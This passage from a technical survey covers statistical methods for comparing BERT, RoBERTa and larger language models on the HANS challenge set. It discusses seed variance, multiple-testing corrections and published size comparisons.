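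The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 templates, each p-value has to be below 0.0017 to count as significant. This raises the constant in the formula from 7.85 to about 15.9, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed. Detecting a 10-point difference on one template with a spread of 12 points would take 46 runs per size instead of 23.

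Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses it within seven groups of related tests, the largest of which has 150.

Both methods are stricter than necessary on HANS, because a run that does well on one lexical-overlap template tends to do well on the others. It is often better to choose one main measure in advance, such as accuracy on all the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap examples, and to report results for the individual templates only as description. Writing the choice down beforehand makes it credible. In *Memory or a Clock?*, the software stored the analysis plan with a digital fingerprint, and nobody could continue the experiment under a changed plan.

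### What papers report

Repeated runs were far from standard when most of the BERT experiments were published. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned random seeds and judged that 48 used them in a risky way. Half of those 48 used a single fixed seed. The sample excluded papers that never mention seeds, so the true proportion with one seed is probably higher.

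The other 24 papers compared models by varying only the seed, which is what this section's formulas assume. Reimers and Gurevych had recommended such comparisons in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017), after finding that the seed alone could make a system look either state-of-the-art or mediocre. Bethard objects that the seed is only one of many settings, and that researchers should tune it along with the others if they want to know which model is best. To learn which kind of model is generally better, he argues, they should vary all the settings, because varying the seed alone samples "a small biased slice" of the possible models.

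The first recommendation doesn't help much with shortcuts, because tuning normally means choosing the run with the best ordinary accuracy, which is almost unrelated to accuracy on HANS among BERT runs. The second has more merit. The number of passes over the data and even the choice of training program can change BERT's average on HANS by several points or more, and the best settings may differ between sizes. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for every pretrained model, so their results compare the sizes only under those settings. Drawing the learning rate and number of passes at random for each run would support a broader claim, but it would increase the spread of results and therefore the number of runs needed.

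Single runs are still common where training is expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that few pretraining comparisons use independent seeds, and cites two from 2026 that did one run per method, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its appendix lists the number of seeds behind each result and mentions a run that failed to converge. Leaving out such failures without saying so makes a method look better and more stable than it is.

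Readers also need to know what the seed controlled. A good example is *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which studies how one model passes traits to another through training data. It states that the seed sets the initial values of the newly added weights and the order of the data, that all five runs use the same dataset, and that the error bars are 95% intervals based on the t-distribution. For challenge sets, Zhou and colleagues' 2020 study recommends separately reporting the variance from single examples and the covariance between examples, which shows whether a spread comes from groups of similar examples.

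### A procedure for comparing two sizes

1. Decide whether the claim is about two released checkpoints or about size in general. With only one checkpoint per size, it has to be the former.
2. Before training, choose one main measure and the smallest difference that would matter. For word overlap, accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent HANS examples is a better choice than the overall score, as long as accuracy on the matching entailment examples is reported too.
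3. Do a pilot of 10 to 20 runs per size. For a claim about size, use a different checkpoint for each run as far as possible.
4. Put the pilot's standard deviations into the formula and round up generously. Double the result if every HANS template will be tested separately.
5. For a claim about size, apply the formula to the number of checkpoints, and add more checkpoints before adding more runs from the same ones.
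6. Plot the individual runs. If they form two separate groups, compare the share of runs in each group as well as the averages.
7. For two released checkpoints, use Welch's test on the runs. For size in general, use the unpaired Multi-Bootstrap with at least 20 checkpoints per size, or Welch's test on the checkpoint averages with fewer.
8. Publish the score of every run, including failed ones, together with the confidence interval for the difference and a description of what each seed controlled.

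## What size comparisons with repeated runs have found

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used a procedure close to this one in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained BERT at five sizes with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every checkpoint five times, for a total of 50 MNLI runs per size. The best-known claims about size and word overlap are usually based on only one released checkpoint of each size.

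### Five sizes of BERT with ten checkpoints each

To make 50 pretraining runs feasible, Zhong and colleagues trained on shorter passages than Google did (128 word pieces instead of 512) and doubled the number of steps. Pretraining still took about 3,840 hours on an eight-core TPU. Their BERT-base and BERT-large scored 2 to 3 points lower on MNLI than the released versions, but accuracy rose with every increase in size. In this table, two runs disagree on an example if only one gets it right. The last column is calculated from the variances that Zhong and colleagues report. All figures are percentages except the number of layers.

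| Size | Layers | MNLI accuracy | Disagreement, same checkpoint | Disagreement, different checkpoints | Pretraining's share of the variance in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 74.3 | 7.2 | 10.7 | 32 |
| Small | 4 | 76.7 | 7.2 | 10.7 | 32 |
| Medium | 8 | 78.9 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 26 |
| Base | 12 | 81.2 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 19 |
| Large | 24 | 83.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 14 |

The standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size, so the ranking of the sizes is reliable for this pretraining recipe. Individual answers vary much more between runs. In Zhong and colleagues' simplest comparison, BERT-large was better than BERT-base on 7% of the examples and worse on 4.5%. But two BERT-base runs from one checkpoint disagree on 8.5%, so each does better than the other on about 4%. Noise could therefore explain almost all of the examples on which BERT-large seemed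 worse.

### Counting the examples on which a larger model is worse

To get past the noise, Zhong and colleagues estimated how often models of each size get each example right. Some examples will still make the larger size look worse by chance, so they built a baseline from groups of mixed sizes. For BERT-mini and BERT-large it works as follows:

1. For each example, subtract the mini models' accuracy from the large models' accuracy.
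2. Find the share of examples where the result is at or below a threshold t, such as −0.4. Call this share D(t).
3. Put five mini and five large checkpoints in group A and the other ten in group B. Any difference between the groups is due to chance.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for the two groups, and call the resulting share D′(t).

If all the seeds are independent, then for any threshold

share of examples on which the larger size is truly worse ≥ average of [D(t) − D′(t)]

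If the large size is at least as good as the mini size on an example, a comparison of two mixed groups is at least as likely to fall below the threshold as a comparison of all the large models with all the mini ones. Such examples therefore add at least as much to D′ as to D on average, so only examples on which the large size is truly worse can make D − D′ positive on average.

With a threshold of −0.4, D was 4.22% and D′ was 0.35%, a difference of 3.87 points. The best threshold gave a difference of about 4 points, or roughly 390 of the 9,815 development examples. BERT-large is therefore worse than BERT-mini on at least about 4% of the examples, even though it is about 10 points more accurate overall. Choosing the threshold after seeing the data inflates this bound by about a tenth in this comparison.

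Treating all 50 runs of each size as independent would raise the bound to 6%, but runs from the same checkpoint are not independent. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in which one small checkpoint in ten always gets an example right and the others never do, while every large checkpoint gets it right in 20% of its runs. The large size is better on average, at 20% against 10%. But with two checkpoints per size, there is a 1% chance that both small ones always get it right, which would make the small size look far better. The mixed groups can never differ by that much, so the baseline would miss this kind of error. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined the five runs from each checkpoint into one set of predictions, which left ten independent sets per size and gave the 4% figure.

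The bound depends on the number of checkpoints. This table compares their method with a standard alternative, which tests each example separately and then corrects for the number of tests:

| Sizes compared | Method | 2 checkpoints per size | 6 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and large | Mixed groups | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Mini and large | Separate tests | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
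| Base and large | Mixed groups | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Base and large | Separate tests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The true share is the same in every column, but more checkpoints reduce the noise, so the method can confirm more of the examples. The true share may well be higher than 4%. Separate tests do badly with few checkpoints because the lowest possible p-value with two checkpoints per size is 1/6.

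Labeling errors explain only part of the result. One of the researchers checked a sample of examples without knowing which group each came from. The label was clearly correct for 66% of the MNLI examples that BERT-mini almost always got right and BERT-large almost always got wrong, compared with 86% of the other examples. One example that BERT-large almost always got wrong has the premise "Impossible." and the hypothesis "Cannot be done.", which is clearly an entailment. The researchers found no pattern among such examples.

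Examples that improve from one model size to another also tend to improve at the next size up. Among examples of similar difficulty for BERT-medium, the gain from small to medium correlated at up to 0.40 with the gain from medium to base. For larger steps, the correlation between the gain from mini to medium and the gain from medium to large was at most 0.33.

### Fine-tuning noise grows with size

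Across the five sizes in the table, runs from the same checkpoint disagree more as BERT gets larger, while the choice of checkpoint matters less. The average variance of a single answer due to fine-tuning rises from 0.036 for mini to 0.043 for large, and the variance due to pretraining falls from 0.017 to 0.007.

Higher accuracy can't explain why fine-tuning noise grows with model size, since a model that is right more often has less room to vary. Zhong and colleagues compared examples that the different sizes got right equally often, and larger models still usually varied more between fine-tuning runs. They found the same on two other tasks, judging whether questions are duplicates and whether movie reviews are positive, except for one reversal between the mini and medium sizes.

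Pretraining accounted for 19% of the disagreement between BERT-base runs in Zhong and colleagues' experiment and 35% in the MultiBERTs experiment, although both experiments measured disagreement on single MNLI answers. Runs from different checkpoints disagreed at a similar rate in the two experiments, around 10%. Runs from the same checkpoint disagreed more in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, so fine-tuning accounted for more of the total.

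Noisier single answers do not necessarily make a test score noisier. On MNLI the extra disagreements cancel out, and the standard deviation of accuracy is no higher for BERT-large than for BERT-mini. The disagreements might not cancel out on a challenge set, where answers change together. Zhong and colleagues' size comparisons use ordinary test examples, so they don't show whether larger models rely less on shortcuts.

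### Do larger models rely less on word overlap?

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, make this claim most directly. They fine-tuned each released BERT and RoBERTa model six times on MNLI, with three seeds at each of two learning rates. They report medians and no measure of spread. These are the median accuracies on HANS's lexical-overlap examples, in percent, after one pass and after six passes over the training data:

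| Model | Passes | Entailment | Non-entailment | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

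Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting non-entailment accuracy from entailment accuracy, so lower is better. This can be misleading because a model that guesses at random scores zero, the same as a perfect one. After six passes, BERT-base scores 18.5 and BERT-large 14.6, which makes them look almost equally good. But BERT-base answered "entailment" on 62% of the pairs where that was right and on 56.5% of the pairs where it was wrong, so it hardly distinguished between them. BERT-large is clearly better on the average of the two accuracies, at 75.3% against 52.8%.

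Bandel and colleagues write that larger models perform "consistently better", but their results include exceptions. After one pass through the training data, BERT-base relied on the heuristic more than the much smaller BERT-medium did (93.7 against 71.2 on their measure, where higher is worse). On a paraphrase test after six passes, RoBERTa-large did slightly worse than RoBERTa-base (70.9 against 68.2).

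The differences between base and large could be luck if scores varied enough between runs, but that spread is missing. If it was 12 points for BERT, as in the 100-run experiment, BERT-large's advantage of about 24 points on the non-entailment examples would be about three standard errors, even allowing for the lower precision of medians. For RoBERTa, Diender's runs suggest a spread of at most 7 points, which would make the large model's advantage of 15.6 points after six passes more than three standard errors. Both claims therefore probably hold for the released models. But a median of six runs doesn't change if the two worst runs fail completely, so these results don't show that every run of RoBERTa-large avoids the shortcut.

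The same data can't establish a claim about size in general. If the standard deviation between BERT checkpoints of the same size were 10 points, for example, a 24-point advantage would be only about 1.5 standard errors. RoBERTa-large's advantage after one pass is 72 points, which would be significant even with a standard deviation of 20 points between checkpoints. Most of that advantage disappears after six passes, so it mainly reflects how quickly the large model stops using the shortcut.

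The claim about longer training is better supported because it compares the same runs at two points in training, which largely cancels out chance differences between checkpoints. BERT-large's accuracy on the non-entailment examples rose from 27.6% to 68.0%, while its ordinary accuracy rose by less than a point. For BERT-base, however, much of the change came from answering "non-entailment" more often, which lowered its accuracy on the entailment examples by 35 points.

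Bandel and colleagues suggest that large models get their advantage from pretraining. They tested how well each pretrained model predicted the words in 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles. On the most predictable fifth of the sentences, the large models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4% to 8% lower than the base models'. On the least predictable fifth, it was 15% lower for BERT and 33% lower for RoBERTa. A model that predicts rare sentences better might also learn more from MNLI's few counterexamples to the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't test that link.

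Tu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about counterexamples. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261. Deleting high-overlap pairs, as described earlier, hurt both large and small models, although it seemed to hurt RoBERTa-large slightly less. Larger models therefore seem to do better mostly because they learn more from the counterexamples, and they need enough of them to do so.

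This may also explain why size helped less on PAWS, a paraphrase test of sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, which has longer and more complex sentences. Ordinary paraphrase data may contain too few PAWS-like pairs for models to learn from.

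The next table compares the released base and large models in both studies. Differences and spreads are in points, and the verdicts for Tu and colleagues' results come from Welch's t-test.

| Study and model | Test | Runs per size | Spread, base and large | Large minus base | Holds for the released models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, BERT | HANS, overall | 5 | 3.4 and 0.6 | +8.9 | Yes |
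| Tu and colleagues, RoBERTa | HANS, overall | 5 | 0.9 and 1.6 | +3.0 | Yes |
| Tu and colleagues, BERT | PAWS | 5 | 0.8 and 1.8 | +4.0 | Yes |
| Tu and colleagues, RoBERTa | PAWS | 5 | 1.9 and 4.8 | −3.1 | No |
| Bandel and colleagues, BERT, six passes | HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 6 | Not reported | +24.5 | Probably |
| Bandel and colleagues, RoBERTa, six passes | HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 6 | Not reported | +15.6 | Probably |

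Tu and colleagues give two different spreads for BERT-base on HANS, 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. BERT-large's advantage over BERT-base is significant with either figure. With the larger one, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage is about 5 to 13 points.

None of the six comparisons establishes a general claim about size, because each uses only one pretrained checkpoint per size. Some might support such a claim if more checkpoints were available. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pretraining accounted for 16% of BERT-large's variance on HANS. If the share were the same in Tu and colleagues' comparisons, both of their HANS results would still be significant. But the confidence interval for the share extends to 67%, and at that value neither result would be significant.

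Zhou and colleagues also found higher average HANS scores for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. This doesn't establish that size caused the difference, because a study that starts from the same released weights repeats only the random variation in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. Agreement between model families is better evidence, because their checkpoints come from separate pretraining runs. The large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all score higher on HANS than the smaller ones, but if size made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in eight.

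### Prompted models

A prompted model has no fine-tuning seed because its weights don't change. Instead, the user puts a few solved examples, called shots, before the question. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes an early test of this approach on HANS, using a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The test is out of date as evidence of what prompted models can do, but it shows what replaces the seed as a source of variation.

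The choice of examples mattered in several ways:

- With no examples, the model put only about 70% of its probability on the two permitted answers, "True" and "False". Two examples raised this to 100%, and for most saved versions of the model, two was also the best number.
- The mix of labels strongly affected the answers. The more "non-entailment" examples the prompt contained, the more often the model predicted that label. Using only "entailment" examples in a two-shot prompt raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%.
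- Alternating or shuffling the labels worked better than grouping them.
- Prompts normally left out the sentence construction being tested. When the researchers allowed it, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples. When they excluded it, adding more usually lowered accuracy.

The last result resembles the effect of adding HANS-like examples to BERT's training data. The researchers concluded that prompting does not automatically prevent a model from overfitting to a narrow set of examples.

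With more examples and an adjusted threshold between the two answers, the prompted model reached 78.6% accuracy. Tu and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa-large averaged about the same, 77.1%, although the prompted model was roughly 1,500 times as large. The older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not do significantly better than chance with any number of examples.

The two prompted models also differed in training data and length of training, and each was pretrained only once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Longer pretraining alone also improved the larger model's results. A fair comparison of prompted models would need to average over many sets of examples, with varied order and label mix, as one averages over seeds in fine-tuning. This would still leave the variation between pretraining runs, which is hardly practical to measure at 530 billion parameters.

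### Seed variation in larger fine-tuned models

Bui and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with Llama-3.2-3B, a model about nine times as large, over ten seeds on 12 language tasks. They fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, here about 2.3 million. The table shows five of the tasks. Agreement is the share of test examples on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all pairs of runs.

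| Task | RoBERTa-large, standard deviation (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, standard deviation (points) | RoBERTa-large, agreement (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| Inference (RTE, GLUE version) | 1.48 | 3.34 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Inference (RTE, SuperGLUE version) | 16.67 | 2.77 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 7.35 | 1.62 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
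| Cause and effect (COPA) | 16.83 | 5.17 | 64.9 | 86.8 |

Llama's accuracy varied less between runs than RoBERTa's on 10 of the 12 tasks, but its runs did not consistently agree more on individual answers. On BoolQ, for example, Llama's spread in accuracy was less than a quarter of RoBERTa's, yet two Llama runs disagreed on 19% of the answers, compared with 13% for two RoBERTa runs.

Failed runs probably account for much of RoBERTa's larger spread. RoBERTa averaged 85.0% on one version of RTE and 72.9% on the other. If about a third of the runs on the second version had failed with scores of 50% and the rest had scored 85%, the average would be 72.9% and the standard deviation 16.7 points, almost exactly as reported. Jordan found a similar problem with BERT-large on a small dataset. Llama's spread may therefore be smaller because LoRA avoids failed runs, and the comparison doesn't isolate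 the effect of size. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA and the different architecture both contributed. They left out MNLI and used no challenge sets.

Behavior that ordinary tests don't measure can still vary a lot in models with billions of parameters. For *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with LoRA, using three seeds for each combination of model and instruction data. They measured 32 cognitive biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean that the model errs in the same direction as people typically do. These are some of the results, together with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

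| Model and instruction data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, Tulu-2 | MMLU accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-7B, Tulu-2 | Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-7B, Tulu-2 | Greater weight on negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| T5-11B, Flan | MMLU accuracy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| T5-11B, Flan | Overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
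| T5-11B, Flan | Judging valid arguments by believability | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Some biases changed sign from seed to seed while MMLU accuracy hardly changed, much as HANS scores vary among BERT runs with equal MNLI accuracy. The table shows some of the largest swings, but many biases were stable. The bias in the last row is the closest to a shortcut in language inference, because the model has to judge whether a conclusion follows and may instead judge whether it sounds true. Its scores barely changed for this model, although they ranged from −0.31 to −0.06 for OLMo-7B trained on Flan.

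The researchers conclude that pretraining shapes these biases more than the instruction data does, because models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias. The pretrained models differ in architecture and training text as well as seed, so the result doesn't show how much the pretraining seed matters.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how often fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets with five seeds each, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests fulfilled varied most for Llama trained for four passes on the Dolly dataset, ranging from 73% to 82% across seeds.

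Part of that range probably comes from randomness in generating the answers. Five equally harmful models tested once each on 440 requests would typically differ by up to about 5 points for this reason alone. The remaining difference is modest and comes from the most extreme case. In every setting, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

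None of these three studies measured reliance on word overlap or negation. Gupta and colleagues tested models of this size on HANS and the Stress Test, but published only averages.

### Does luck matter less in larger models?

Large models could vary less between runs simply because their accuracy is closer to 100%, which leaves less room for runs to differ. For example, accuracy on subject-object swaps varied much less between runs of RoBERTa-base than between runs of BERT-base. RoBERTa-large's median accuracy on all the lexical-overlap non-entailment examples was 92.4%, which suggests that further gains would leave little variation there.

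But a better model can also vary more between runs on a construction where the weaker model almost always failed, as RoBERTa-base does on passives. The spread between runs may therefore grow before it shrinks as models improve on a construction, and two model sizes can be on opposite sides of the point where it is widest.

In Zhou and colleagues' 2020 survey, the large models varied more on negation than the smaller ones. Both sizes averaged between 55% and 62%, so how much room the scores had to vary can't explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning noise grows with model size, even on examples of equal difficulty. RoBERTa-large's larger spread on PAWS fits this pattern, though five seeds are weak evidence.

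The evidence from models with billions of parameters is mixed. Llama-3.2-3B was more stable than RoBERTa-large on most tasks, and Ginjala and colleagues' speech model varied less on unfamiliar recordings at 8 billion parameters than at 2 billion. Neither comparison tested shortcuts in language inference, and the Llama comparison changed both model size and training method.

On present evidence, larger models have higher averages on HANS, and their scores vary less between runs when they come close to solving it. On harder tests such as negation, however, their runs can differ more. Researchers could test whether this is a general effect of size without any new training, because Zhong and colleagues also ran their models on HANS and the Stress Test and released the predictions for ten checkpoints at each of five sizes. If the standard deviation were 6 points both between and within checkpoints,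 ten checkpoints per size would be enough to detect a difference of about 8 points between two sizes.
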